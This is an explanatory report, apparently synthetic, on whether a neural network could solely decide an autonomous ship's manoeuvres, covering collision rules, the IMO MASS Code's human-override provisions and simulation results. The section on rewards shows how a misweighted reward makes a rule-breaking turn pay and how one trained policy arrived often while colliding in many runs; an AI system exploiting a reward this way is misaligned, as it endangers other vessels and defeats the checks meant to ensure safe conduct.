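# Can a neural network be the sole decision maker on an autonomous ship, and how accurate would it have to be?

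## What would it mean for a neural network to be the only decision maker on a ship?

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. The term covers both a crewed freighter whose computer suggests course changes and an uncrewed ship that crosses a harbour by itself. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for such ships, the MASS Code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a ship counts as autonomous if its technology can verifiably control actions without human intervention. This definition covers both ordinary software, in which engineers have written down what the ship does in each situation, and neural networks.

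A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image or the distances and speeds of nearby ships. The function multiplies them by weights, adds the results, passes the sums through a simple non-linear step, and repeats this over several layers to produce the output numbers. In the simplest kind of training, a computer repeatedly compares the output with a known right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. No engineer wrote the rule that the finished network follows, and usually nobody can read that rule off the weights, although the network may perform very well. A network "decides" only in the sense that its output sets the ship's course or speed and the machinery carries it out.

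### From sensor to rudder

On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch looks out, checks the radar, works out what the other ships are doing, and orders a change of course if one is needed. An autonomous ship has to perform the same steps of sensing, understanding the situation, deciding and steering. Neural networks have a role in each step, but they are better established in some than in others.

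Sensing starts with radar, which gives the bearing and distance of whatever reflects its pulses. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two usual kinds. S-band radar has the longer wavelength and is less affected by bad weather such as rain and snow, but it resolves distance only to 10–30 metres. X-band radar resolves 1–15 metres and shows small boats and buoys better. Through the automatic identification system (AIS), each ship also broadcasts its identity, size, position, course and speed by radio. AIS has a long range and weather barely affects it, but a crew can switch it off and some signals are false. Cameras show what kind of object is present, unless haze, darkness or glare obscures it. Neural networks are best suited to camera images, where they find and classify ships and can reduce haze before other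 systems use the picture.

The software must understand the situation around the ship as well as detect objects. A study by the classification society DNV GL (now DNV) for the European Maritime Safety Agency defines situational awareness as perceiving the things around the ship, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do next. The software must first work out that a radar echo, an AIS message and a shape in the camera image are all the same tanker. One system described by Liu and colleagues uses distance and angle to match ships that a neural network has found in the image to AIS messages. Other networks, trained on old AIS tracks, forecast where a ship will be some minutes from now, and some of them take into account how ships react to one another. Forecasts need to include these reactions because a ship that turns to avoid a second one may turn into the path of a third.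 *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues* (He, 2024) gives this as the reason an officer has to watch even ships that pose no danger.

Liu and colleagues divide decision-making methods into written rules, methods that simulate the ship's motion and search for a good manoeuvre, learned methods, and hybrids of these. *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea* (Burmeister and Constapel, 2021) reviews 48 publications from 2015 to 2020. Most used some form of model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates the next stretch of time and picks the best sequence of actions. Deep learning was rare, though its share was rising. Whatever the method, the output is usually a new course, a new speed or a set of waypoints.

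Steering turns that output into rudder and engine commands. The classical tool is a PID controller, a short formula that sets the rudder according to how far the ship is off its heading, how long it has been off and how fast the error is changing. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) lists heading control and track-following among the tasks for which researchers have trained neural networks to replace classical controllers. But a good formula for holding a heading already exists, so whether to trust a network with the ship depends on how it chooses the heading, not on whether it also replaces that formula.

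### Days, minutes and seconds

Decisions on a ship are made on very different time scales. The voyage plan covers hours to days and sets the speed, the fuel use and the route, such as which way to go round an island. Collision avoidance takes minutes. In an emergency, such as when another ship turns the wrong way at close range, there may be only seconds to decide.

Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, built a system along these lines, with a separate algorithm for each scale. The top algorithm, which can run before departure, finds the shortest path around fixed obstacles and then adjusts it to save energy. The middle one runs periodically during the voyage, following the planned path and changing it to avoid moving ships as the traffic rules require. The bottom one handles emergencies, including ships that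 ignore the rules, by comparing a limited set of candidate manoeuvres. This method is cruder than the middle algorithm's optimisation, but it still gives a usable answer when the middle algorithm finds none. The system uses no neural network, and Eriksen and colleagues tested it in three simulated scenarios.

The time scale also determines whether anyone else can stop a bad decision. Someone ashore has time to review a voyage plan and reject a poor one, but not to review a manoeuvre that has to begin within five seconds. So voyage planning is easy to hand over to a network compared with deciding how to manoeuvre when two ships meet.

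### Two ships on crossing courses

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) govern encounters between ships. They apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate.

Two motor ships approach each other in clear weather. Ship A steers north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Ship B, four nautical miles further north and four further east, steers west at the same speed. From A's bridge, B appears 45 degrees to the right of the bow. Ten minutes later, B is half as far away but appears at the same angle. Under Rule 7, as printed in the U.S. Coast Guard's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change.

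Software expresses the same thing in two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the moment at which the ships will be nearest to each other if neither changes course or speed. The time to it is the TCPA, and the distance between the ships at that moment is the DCPA. If $r$ is B's position relative to A and $v$ is B's velocity relative to A, then

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad \text{DCPA} = |\,r + v \cdot \text{TCPA}\,|.$$

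Here $r = (4, 4)$ nautical miles and $v = (-12, -12)$ knots, so the TCPA is 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes. The DCPA is zero, so the ships will collide unless action is taken. Most of the methods Burmeister and Constapel reviewed start to act when both numbers fall below some threshold.

Under Rule 15, A is the give-way vessel because B is on its starboard (right-hand) side. A must keep clear and, if it can, should avoid crossing ahead of B. B is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed. Rule 16 calls for A to act early and substantially, and Rule 8 calls for a change large enough for the other ship to notice. If A turned 5 degrees to starboard after five minutes, the ships would pass less than a fifth of a nautical mile apart, ignoring the time the turn itself takes, and B's officer might not notice the turn. With a 30-degree turn, A would pass behind B's stern, about 1.1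 miles away.

B's part is arguably harder to automate than A's, though it looks easier. B must keep its course and speed until it becomes apparent that A is not taking proper action. Rule 17 then allows B to manoeuvre, though B should avoid turning to port (left) if it can, since A is on that side and may yet turn to starboard. Once the ships are so close that A can no longer prevent the collision alone, B must act. Burmeister and Constapel accordingly divide the encounter into four stages. In the first, both ships may manoeuvre freely; in the second, A must give way; in the third, B may act; and in the fourth, B must act. The rules don't define any of these stages by time or distance. Most of the published algorithms cover only the first two, because the later ones require much better knowledge of how one's own ship responds.

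The other two basic encounters are meeting head-on and overtaking. When motor ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. An overtaking ship, legally one coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side), keeps clear. These rules apply only while the ships can see each other. In fog, no ship is designated give-way or stand-on, and Rule 19 requires every ship that detects a danger by radar to take avoiding action. Rule 2 also requires regard for special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, a requirement that trained officers understand but that is very hard to express in code.

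### Learned policies and reinforcement learning

A learned policy is a neural network trained to map what the ship senses to a manoeuvre. One reason to train a policy is that rules for choosing a manoeuvre are hard to write by hand. Engineers mostly use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, usually in simulation. The policy picks a manoeuvre, the simulator moves the ships, and a formula calculates a score called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that choices that led to more reward become more likely. After enough simulated voyages, the policy may steer sensibly, perhaps even in situations that no engineer thought to describe.

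*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete example, a neural network policy tried on a 17-ton unmanned vessel. The policy uses data from charts, satellite positioning, AIS and radar to choose one of eighteen headings every second, and a PID controller does the steering. In training, the policy was rewarded for getting nearer to its destination, with a large bonus for arriving. It was penalized slightly for each time step, more for coming close to obstacles, and heavily for colliding or leaving the permitted water.

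That list contains no term for the COLREGs. A learned policy does not store the rules explicitly, and it will follow them only as far as the reward, the simulated traffic or some added constraint favoured compliance. Engineers can add reward terms for compliance. Cui and colleagues did so in a policy they trained for comparison, which received a fixed bonus for each compliant manoeuvre.

### What "sole" means

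A ship can use a neural network without making it the decision maker. In the most limited arrangement, the network handles only perception. It detects a fishing boat at a certain bearing, for example, and rule-based code then computes the closest point of approach, classifies the encounter and chooses the manoeuvre. The network still influences the outcome, since the code will not avoid a boat that the network misses. But an engineer can read the code that makes the decision, and after an accident an investigator can establish whether the network or the code failed.

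A second possibility is to let the network choose while a human watches. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* calls this supervised autonomy. The system acts without waiting for approval, and an operator who sees its intentions in real time can stop or override it. The override helps only if the operator is paying attention. When DNV GL studied one control centre supervising three unmanned ships, it concluded that the operator could not follow all the decisions of all three at once. It therefore took the requirement that the operator is "always informed" to mean that the information is always available. In the crossing encounter above, 20 minutes is ample time to intervene, but only if the operator isn't too busy with another ship to notice the problem.

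The check can also be a safety layer, which is separate software that blocks or replaces the policy's chosen manoeuvre if it is unsafe. Cui and colleagues used a version that calculates whether each of the eighteen headings would lead to a collision within a short horizon (they give five control steps as an example) and removes those that would, so the policy can only pick from the rest. They also kept a qualified operator in the cabin, who could switch to manual control at any moment. With these two safeguards, the network was not the sole decision maker in their trials.

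If both safeguards are removed, the network is the sole decision maker. It is a learned policy whose choices the ship carries out with no independent check and no human able to intervene in time. The PID controller that holds the heading is not a check, because it holds whatever heading it is given, even a disastrous one. Under the MASS Code, a master keeps overall responsibility for the ship even when not on board, and in DNV's category of full autonomy, a human can override the system in exceptional circumstances. But the network is still the sole decision maker if that person would learn of its mistake only after the collision. The question in this report is about this case, in which the network's output alone determines whether ship A makes its 30-degree turn.

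## Do today's rules allow it, and how do ships in service decide?

Under the MASS Code, a neural network may order ship A's 30-degree turn without prior human approval. But it is not allowed to be the sole decision maker, because the Code calls for a person who can take over in time and for safeguards that work independently of the system they guard. Both answers are less firm than they sound, because the Code is voluntary for now and much of its wording leaves the difficult judgements to national authorities.

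IMO adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111), with effect from 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the minimum size as 500 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume), and chapter I generally covers only international voyages. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service. It applies to an eligible cargo ship only where the authority of the flag state (the country that registers the ship) considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient.

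### What the software may decide

The Code does not mention neural networks or machine learning. IMO wrote it to be technology-neutral, so the same provisions apply to a trained network and a hand-written program. The owner specifies, for each function and each phase of the voyage, whether people or software perform it and who supervises. A ship could therefore avoid traffic by itself in open water and have a crew at the controls in harbour. Legal 500's *Autonomous Ships, Emerging Risks* (2026) describes a separate IMO scale that ranks whole ships by degree of autonomy, up to degree four, where the ship's operating system decides by itself. The Code has no such scale.

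Chapter 16 splits navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and following the route. Any or all of these may be autonomous, but the master's role differs between them. Software may draw up the voyage plan, but the navigation system should be unable to use the plan, or any change to it, until the master has verified and approved it. The system needs no such approval to avoid a collision. It must act in good time, within the ship's safe operating limits and in line with the COLREGs. It must base its action on an assessment of the risk and of what is needed to avoid it, and the action must not create another intolerable risk.

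So the Code calls for human approval where there is time for it. The boundary is a little blurred, because a ship that turns to avoid another also leaves its planned track. When the system is following a route, the Code calls for it to stay within set limits of deviation and to alert the master if circumstances force the ship off the plan. Since an alert is not a request for permission, the natural reading is that ship A's network may turn at once while the system alerts the master, but must wait for the master's approval before taking a new route round the other side of an island.

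The requirement for a risk assessment is hard to apply to a learned policy, because a policy like the one Cui and colleagues trained can choose the right turn without producing a separate estimate of risk for an inspector to examine. A developer could record the DCPA and TCPA beside each decision, but those numbers would describe the encounter without explaining why the network chose that turn.

### The person who has to be able to take over

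Under paragraph 8.7.3, every MASS should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre, a control room away from the ship. If anyone is on board, the master has to be too. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time.

Paragraph 8.7.2 is stricter. The crew and remote operators who manage the ship should always be able and prepared to take over its autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". The stated reason is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations. Under other provisions, operators need ample time and enough information to understand the situation, and the software must let them override it quickly enough to keep the risk low. The override should be simple to use, independent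 of the navigation system and immediate in effect (paragraph 16.5).

A ship whose network is the sole decision maker does not, by definition, meet these provisions. It is hard to read 8.7.2 as letting an owner run a whole voyage that way.

The rules are less clear about emergencies. If a close encounter leaves only seconds to act, the network decides alone, even if the control room can override it. The Code doesn't specify how long "ample time" is. A national authority could keep the ship out of waters where such encounters are likely, or accept that the network will decide alone for those few seconds. The Code seems to allow either.

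Chapter 8 is in Part II of the Code, whose principles apply in all cases. Chapter 16, which contains the approval of voyage plans and the independent override, is in Part III, and an authority may agree to waive chapters of that part depending on what the ship does. An owner who wanted to remove human control would therefore find 8.7 the harder obstacle. IMO set no limit on how many ships one operator may watch. The Code only gives the example that an authority may need to review its assumptions if a second ship joins a control centre whose operators are approved for one.

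The master's responsibility doesn't depend on the Code alone. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, to which the MASS Code has to conform, obliges the states that have joined it to ensure that every ship under their flag has a qualified master and officers in charge. Rule 2 of the COLREGs leaves the owner, master and crew answerable for the consequences of neglect. Neither treaty treats software as a responsible party. Under the Code, a master ashore would still be responsible for the ship's safe operation even with no practical chance to stop a bad turn. The Code also calls for software to be traceable to the companies that develop, deploy or operate it, but it leaves national law and the courts to divide the blame between them and the master after a collision.

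### Operational envelope and fallback state

A national authority approves a MASS only for the conditions set out in its operational envelope, a document that covers the area of operation, traffic, weather, communications coverage and the division of tasks between people and software. Each system also has its own limits, called its operational design domain, and should be able to detect whether it is within them.

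Suppose a ship's envelope allows wind up to 25 knots and no more than ten other ships within six nautical miles. If fog reduces visibility below what the network reading the camera images needs, that network is outside its design domain. If radar and AIS are still good enough for the approved operation, the ship remains inside its envelope and continues in what the Code calls a degraded state. Otherwise, it must enter a fallback state, a predefined state for when it can no longer stay within the envelope, such as slowing down, holding its position or anchoring. The owner chooses the fallback states, and the Code requires them to be risk-assessed and the ship to notify its operators when it enters one. If the ship cannot stay in a fallback state either, contingency plans apply.

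Stopping, the obvious fallback, isn't always safe. Suppose that in the crossing encounter, ship A turns 30 degrees after five minutes to pass behind ship B, the stand-on vessel. If B's system loses its cameras and stops the ship about eleven minutes into the encounter, B comes to rest almost exactly on A's new track (ignoring the distance B needs to stop). The right fallback therefore depends on the traffic, and choosing it is itself a navigational decision that a person or a system has to make correctly.

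With a learned policy, it is also hard to detect when the ship reaches the edge of its design domain. Instruments can measure wind speed and software can count ships on the radar, but no instrument measures whether current traffic patterns resemble the encounters the network trained on, and its performance may depend on that resemblance.

Chapter 7 of the Code also requires the owner's safety measures to deal with both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. An example of the second kind, called a common-cause failure, is heavy rain that hides a small boat from both camera and radar. The measures should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is greater. Fallback states count as layers, so an owner might argue that a network plus a well-tested fallback is enough. That argument only works if something other than the network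 decides when to fall back, because a network that has misjudged an encounter will often stay in normal operation.

### Explaining a choice that nobody wrote down

Paragraph 10.4 calls for software that is transparent and explainable throughout its operational life and for all its decision-making. If this means that someone must be able to explain each manoeuvre, a network's unreadable weights are a serious problem. But the paragraph's stated purpose is only that the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A developer can supply all of that for a network by documenting the training data, the reward and the tests.

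The modest reading is probably more workable, and it fits the Code's neutrality about technology. It is still somewhat in tension with paragraph 8.7.1, under which operators should be able to understand and interpret the system's output. An operator who sees "new course 030" on a screen understands the order, but it is less clear whether the operator must also understand why the network chose 030 and not 020. The reason may be more useful than the course itself to an operator who has to decide within a minute whether to override.

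After an accident, investigators would rely on the ship's logs, which must be detailed enough to reconstruct its operation, including its automated decisions, and must be kept for at least 30 days. For a neural network, a log could contain the sensor inputs, the version of the weights and the resulting order. An investigator could then feed the same inputs to the same network and get the same turn, or vary the inputs and watch the output change. Neither test is possible with a human officer. The tests would show what the network did, but they wouldn't give a reason for the turn.

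The Code also makes it difficult to let a policy keep learning at sea. Software updates that may affect a system's stability can trigger an additional survey, and the owner has to re-evaluate the description of the ship's operation when the software changes. New weights are in practice new software, so a policy that adjusted its weights every night would need either constant re-approval or an authority willing to approve the learning process in advance. The Code has no specific procedure for the second option.

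### As safe as a conventional ship

Under paragraphs 6.2 and 7.1 of the Code, the network has to provide the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The Code includes a few numbers, such as the 30 days of stored data, but neither it nor its annexes set a required accuracy, a maximum failure rate or a permitted probability of collision. The model form for the operational envelope has a traffic limit of no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, but the applicant fills in X. The Code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which gives an engineer little help in setting a limit.

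The standard is open to interpretation in other ways too. "Expected" could refer to the accident record that crewed ships have, or to the better record they would have if everybody followed the rules. "Conventional ship" covers both a new tanker with a large crew and an old coaster with a tired one. Paragraph 7.1 covers only the safety of the people on board, the environment and the MASS itself. If an uncrewed freighter collides with a fishing boat, the people most likely to die are on the fishing boat. Taken alone, 7.1 would let an owner leave them out, but an owner could hardly do so because the provisions on collision avoidance and fallback states cover risks to other ships.

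In practice, the owner and the flag state's authority have to agree on the criteria case by case. The process has five steps: a preliminary design, its approval, testing, final approval and operation. The owner starts from a description of what the ship will do and where, then assesses the risks and proposes a test plan. The plan has to cover incorrect and unexpected inputs as well as faults. Simulation may form part of the testing but should not replace full-scale tests. The Code also lists established methods that applicants can use for the risk assessment, including the standard IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by their probability of failure. However, the Code adopts none of these methods' numbers as a limit for ships.

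Leaving the number open has some justification. A rate that suits a small freighter on a sheltered fjord would be wrong for a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and in 2026 nobody has enough operating experience to set one for every ship. But without a set number, two authorities can approve the same network on different terms, and an owner cannot tell in advance what the network has to achieve.

A ship can start operating under a provisional certificate, limited to a certain area and period, while trials continue. During those trials the Code calls for extra safeguards beyond those in the final design, and these may include a different mode of operation. A network meant to decide alone would therefore have to be tested while it was not deciding alone. The owner would need to record every intervention and work out what would have happened without it.

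### Voluntary until 2032

The Code supplements existing treaties such as SOLAS and the COLREGs, which continue to bind autonomous ships during its voluntary phase. A flag state could in principle approve a ship on looser terms than the Code's, though other states might not welcome that ship into their ports. gCaptain, a shipping news site, warns against reading the Code's adoption as approval of fleets of unmanned ships under AI control. It considers the Code significant because IMO now treats these ships as a category that needs its own rules, whereas flag states previously relied on experimental approvals.

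IMO wants to gather experience before it makes the Code binding through a new chapter XVI of SOLAS. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), work on the mandatory version continues in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's road map calls for governments to supply data on how the voluntary Code works in practice, with several interim summaries and then a comprehensive report. Towards the end, it also calls for an assessment of whether the mandatory Code is mature enough, and the 2032 date may be revised.

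Next, the Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO body that adopted the Code, is due to take up the framework for collecting this experience at its 112th session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December, it had decided nothing about the framework. What governments report will matter especially for learned policies. If they report only accidents, the data will contain few cases for years, whereas reporting every human override would show much sooner how often the software goes wrong.

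Saudi Arabia wants self-navigating ships in its waters by the end of 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Saudi Arabia wants autonomous ships in its waters* (2026). That is more than four years before the mandatory Code is due. The head of the country's transport authority has said that trials with shipbuilders and classification societies are close to their final stages.

### Classification societies and the EU

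Classification societies are private organisations that inspect ships and write technical rules for them. A flag state can authorise a society to issue the MASS safety certificate on its behalf, so the people examining a learned policy will often work for a society such as DNV or the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). The societies' own rules for autonomous functions therefore matter a good deal, especially while the Code sets no numerical requirements.

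Classification societies are still developing ways to test these systems. PortNews' *Lloyd’s Register and UK research institute sign three-year maritime autonomy pact* describes an agreement between the classification society Lloyd's Register and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The agreement provides a framework for a proposed programme to establish test methods and safety criteria for autonomous maritime systems. Claudene Sharp-Patel, the technical director of Lloyd's Register, says the test is whether there is "reliable evidence that it can operate safely", in addition to whether the technology works.

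Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations, and that autonomy still relies on people on board or ashore. This is an executive's opinion and not a class rule, but it suggests that at least one senior person in the industry thinks it unrealistic to seek approval for a network as sole decision maker.

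The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, applies to ships only indirectly. It classes AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an independent check before sale. These products include marine equipment, but the Act largely leaves marine equipment to existing sector law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it sets technical and testing standards for this equipment. Those requirements include human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the Act, too, sets no numerical accuracy target. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

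### Who decides on ships at sea

Legal 500 reported in November 2026 that no degree-four ship exists anywhere and that most autonomous ships run short routes because they are still in early development and testing. The report is a legal overview rather than a register of ships, but it agrees with what is publicly known about the best-known vessels. Accounts of these ships tend to include how far a ship went and who was on board, but give much less detail about whether a trained network or written code chose each turn.

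The *Yara Birkeland*, the usual example of an autonomous cargo ship, is an 80-metre electric container ship with room for 120 standard containers. It carries fertiliser in Norway and has been in commercial operation since 2022. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, started the service with a crew on board who could take control. Legal 500 calls the ship autonomous but doesn't describe how its software chooses a manoeuvre. Ships that run on hand-written software are also called autonomous, so the ship's record is not evidence for learned policies. A ship that trades only within Norway is also outside the MASS Code's formal scope, unless Norway chooses to apply the code.

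Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, funded by the Nippon Foundation, has tested several ships on ordinary coastal routes. In early 2022 the container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of nearly 800 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay, through some of the busiest water in the country. A crew was on board and a support centre ashore could take over, so the trip demonstrated supervised autonomy in heavy traffic. The length of the voyage doesn't show how much of the software was learned or how often people stepped in, and we would need to know both to judge what the trip implies about a network deciding alone.

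Naval vessels have gone further in removing the crew. The U.S. Navy's *Sea Hunter*, a 40-metre trimaran that began as a project of the defence research agency DARPA, sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with nobody on board except for short visits by people from an escort vessel. The escort kept people close by in case something went wrong, and most of the route crosses open ocean with little traffic. The MASS Code does not apply to warships, though the COLREGs do. The software that chose *Sea Hunter*'s manoeuvres is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which of its decisions were learned.

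Cui and colleagues did disclose how decisions were divided on their much smaller boat. The network chose the heading, subject to a safety layer and an operator in the cabin.

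## How does a neural network choose a ship's manoeuvres, and how well has it done in tests?

A trained neural network takes in numbers describing its own ship and the traffic around it, and outputs an order for the engine and rudder or for the autopilot. It does this at intervals ranging from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. Nearly all published tests have been run in simulation rather than at sea. In these tests, the better networks reached their destination in roughly eight to ten runs out of ten. Collision rates ranged from about zero in simple two-ship encounters to 45% of runs in a crowded anchorage.

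### What goes in and what comes out

*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy in enough detail to examine its parts. (Later papers cite the 2022 journal version as Heiberg et al.) The policy steers a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship along a planned path on calm water.

Six of the network's inputs describe the ship: forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn, distance from the path and two measures of how far its heading is off. The rest come from simulated range sensors that reach 1,500 metres in every direction. When Larsen and colleagues fed every sensor reading into the network, training stalled, so they grouped the sensors into sectors, narrow ahead and wide astern. For each sector, the network receives one number for how far the ship could go before the gap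 between obstacles becomes too narrow, and two for the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle.

Because of this compression, the policy cannot distinguish a large ship from a small one, or two ships in a sector from one. The sensor range would also be much too short for a full-size ship. In the crossing encounter between ships A and B, which close at 17 knots, B would come within 1,500 metres less than three minutes before the collision.

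This network outputs two numbers, a forward thrust and a turning force, so it also replaces the autopilot. Cui and colleagues' policy only picks a heading, but it processes a sequence of recent observations rather than a single snapshot, because a heavy boat keeps turning after the rudder is centred and a current may be pushing it sideways. It also receives an overhead picture of the surroundings.

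### How a reward stands in for the rules

At each step, Larsen and colleagues' simulator calculates the reward as

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{path}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{avoid}} + r_{\text{time}},$$

or, if the ship has collided, as a fixed penalty. The path term is largest when the ship moves fast along its path and stays close to it. The time term is a small constant penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between making progress and keeping clear. For moving ships, the avoidance term subtracts ten times a risk index for each ship in range:

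$$\text{risk} = 0.3\sqrt{u_{\text{DCPA}}\,u_{\text{TCPA}}} + 0.3\,u_{\text{distance}} + 0.2\,u_{\text{bearing}} + 0.2\,u_{\text{approach}}.$$

Each $u$ is a score of at most 1. The first two are high when the closest approach will be near and soon, and $u_{\text{distance}}$ is high when the other ship is already close.

The last two scores bring in the COLREGs indirectly, as none of the terms is an explicit rule. The bearing score is 1 for a ship 45 degrees to starboard and 0.44 for a ship 45 degrees to port. In a head-on meeting, the policy loses less reward by turning to starboard, which puts the other ship on its port side, as Rule 14 requires. The approach score is the share of the other ship's speed that is directed at one's own ship, and it becomes negative once the other ship is moving away. The policy therefore loses more reward by crossing ahead of a ship than by passing behind it,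 in line with Rule 15. Larsen and colleagues found these weights by trial, starting from values in the literature that emphasised DCPA and TCPA and shifting weight to the other scores until the policy behaved as they wanted.

### When breaking a rule pays

A simpler reward shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the training software scores a whole encounter as

$$R = 10\,p \;-\; 20\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\tfrac{d}{2}\right) \;-\; 10\,v \;-\; 100\,c,$$

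where $p$ is the progress towards the destination in nautical miles, $d$ is the closest distance to the other ship in nautical miles, $v$ is 1 if the ship broke a rule, and $c$ is 1 if it collided.

Ship A is steering north at 12 knots and must give way to B, which is coming from starboard. This time, suppose that A's destination is far away and 30 degrees to the left of its present course. After five minutes, A has two sensible-looking options:

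- It can turn 30 degrees to starboard, pass behind B, hold that course for 15 minutes and then head for its destination.
- It can turn 30 degrees to port at once, which points it straight at its destination but takes it across B's bow.

If B holds its course and the time taken to turn is ignored, the ships are 1.1 miles apart at their closest either way. Over the next 25 minutes A sails five miles in both cases, but the starboard turn brings it only 3.5 miles nearer to its destination.

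| A's manoeuvre | Progress | Distance penalty | Rule penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starboard, behind B | 35 | −9 | 0 | 26 |
| Port, across B's bow | 50 | −9 | −10 | 31 |

Training on this reward would favour the port turn, although Rule 15 requires A to avoid crossing ahead if it can. Doubling the rule penalty to 20 fixes this encounter, since the port turn then scores only 21. But the penalty has to exceed the value of the progress lost in the detour, which is 15 points here and would be 30 if three miles were lost. A fixed penalty will therefore be too small for some encounters. If the penalty is very large, the policy may learn to make long detours around any traffic to which a rule might apply. Somebody also still has to write the code that determines whether $v$ is 0 or 1, which is much of the work that learning was supposed to avoid.

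Something similar may have happened in a real experiment. *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of the Singapore Strait. Its reward gives a ship 200 points for arriving and takes away 50 for leaving the area, but only 20 for each step in which the ship's hull overlaps another. A collision does not end the run, so a ship that overlaps another for one step and then arrives keeps most of its reward. In the strait's western traffic lanes, a policy trained on this reward alone reached 99.5% of its destinations and collided in 56% of its runs. Pham and colleagues do not attribute the collisions to the sizes of the rewards and penalties.

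### How training changes the network

The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy does not put out a single manoeuvre during training but a probability for each one, and the software draws from these at random so that different manoeuvres get tried. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. The difference between what followed and what the critic predicted is called the advantage, $A$. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights to increase

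$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability of the chosen manoeuvre divided by its old probability.

For example, suppose the policy gave a starboard turn a probability of 20%, and the turn went better than the critic predicted. The advantage is then positive, so raising the probability increases the expression, but only up to a limit set by the clip function. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, set $\epsilon$ to 0.15, so raising the probability above 23% (20% × 1.15) brings no further gain in this update. The advantage comes from a small number of noisy runs, and without the limit one lucky turn could change the policy too much. The software then runs new voyages with the adjusted network and repeats the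 process. Zhang and colleagues did this for five million simulation steps.

Training also discounts future rewards and penalties. Zhang and colleagues and Pham and colleagues both multiply them by 0.99 for every decision in between. When A has been on its course for five minutes, the collision with B is 15 minutes away. With a decision every ten seconds, as in Pham and colleagues' simulator, the collision penalty keeps 40% of its value. With a decision every second, it would keep about 0.01%, and training would barely favour the early action that Rule 16 requires. This is a good reason to penalise a dangerous DCPA and TCPA immediately, as Larsen and colleagues do, rather than wait for the collision.

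### Learning from recorded ship tracks

A network can learn by imitation, training on situations that real ships were in. Whatever the ship did next counts as the right answer, so the network needs no reward. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their position, course and speed, supplies millions of examples.

Pham and colleagues used about 141 million AIS records from 2024, covering more than 30,000 vessels in eight areas of the Singapore Strait. They turned each recorded passage of a large cargo ship or tanker into the task of travelling from where that ship started to where it anchored or left the area. The policy receives the ship's recent movement, its goal and the movements of the ten nearest ships within a nautical mile. It outputs changes in position and heading for the next four ten-second steps. They trained the policy on data from January to September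 and tested it on data from October to December.

When a network learns to steer by imitating recorded ships, its errors build up. A small mistake puts the ship where no recorded ship was, so the network has fewer examples to go by and its next mistake may be larger. Comparing a predicted track with the recorded one is therefore a poor test of whether the policy can steer. In one anchorage area, a published forecasting model stayed closer to the recorded tracks than any of the policies did, but it reached only 53% of its destinations, while the better of two imitation policies reached 89%.

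Across four anchorage areas and 21,341 test passages, that imitation policy reached 78% to 93% of its destinations on time. It collided in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the area. In the worst area, the median closest distance to another hull was 8.5 metres, compared with 76 metres for the recorded ships. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the share of arrivals by up to eight percentage points but hardly changed the collision rate. A safety layer cut the collision rate to 1% to 3%.

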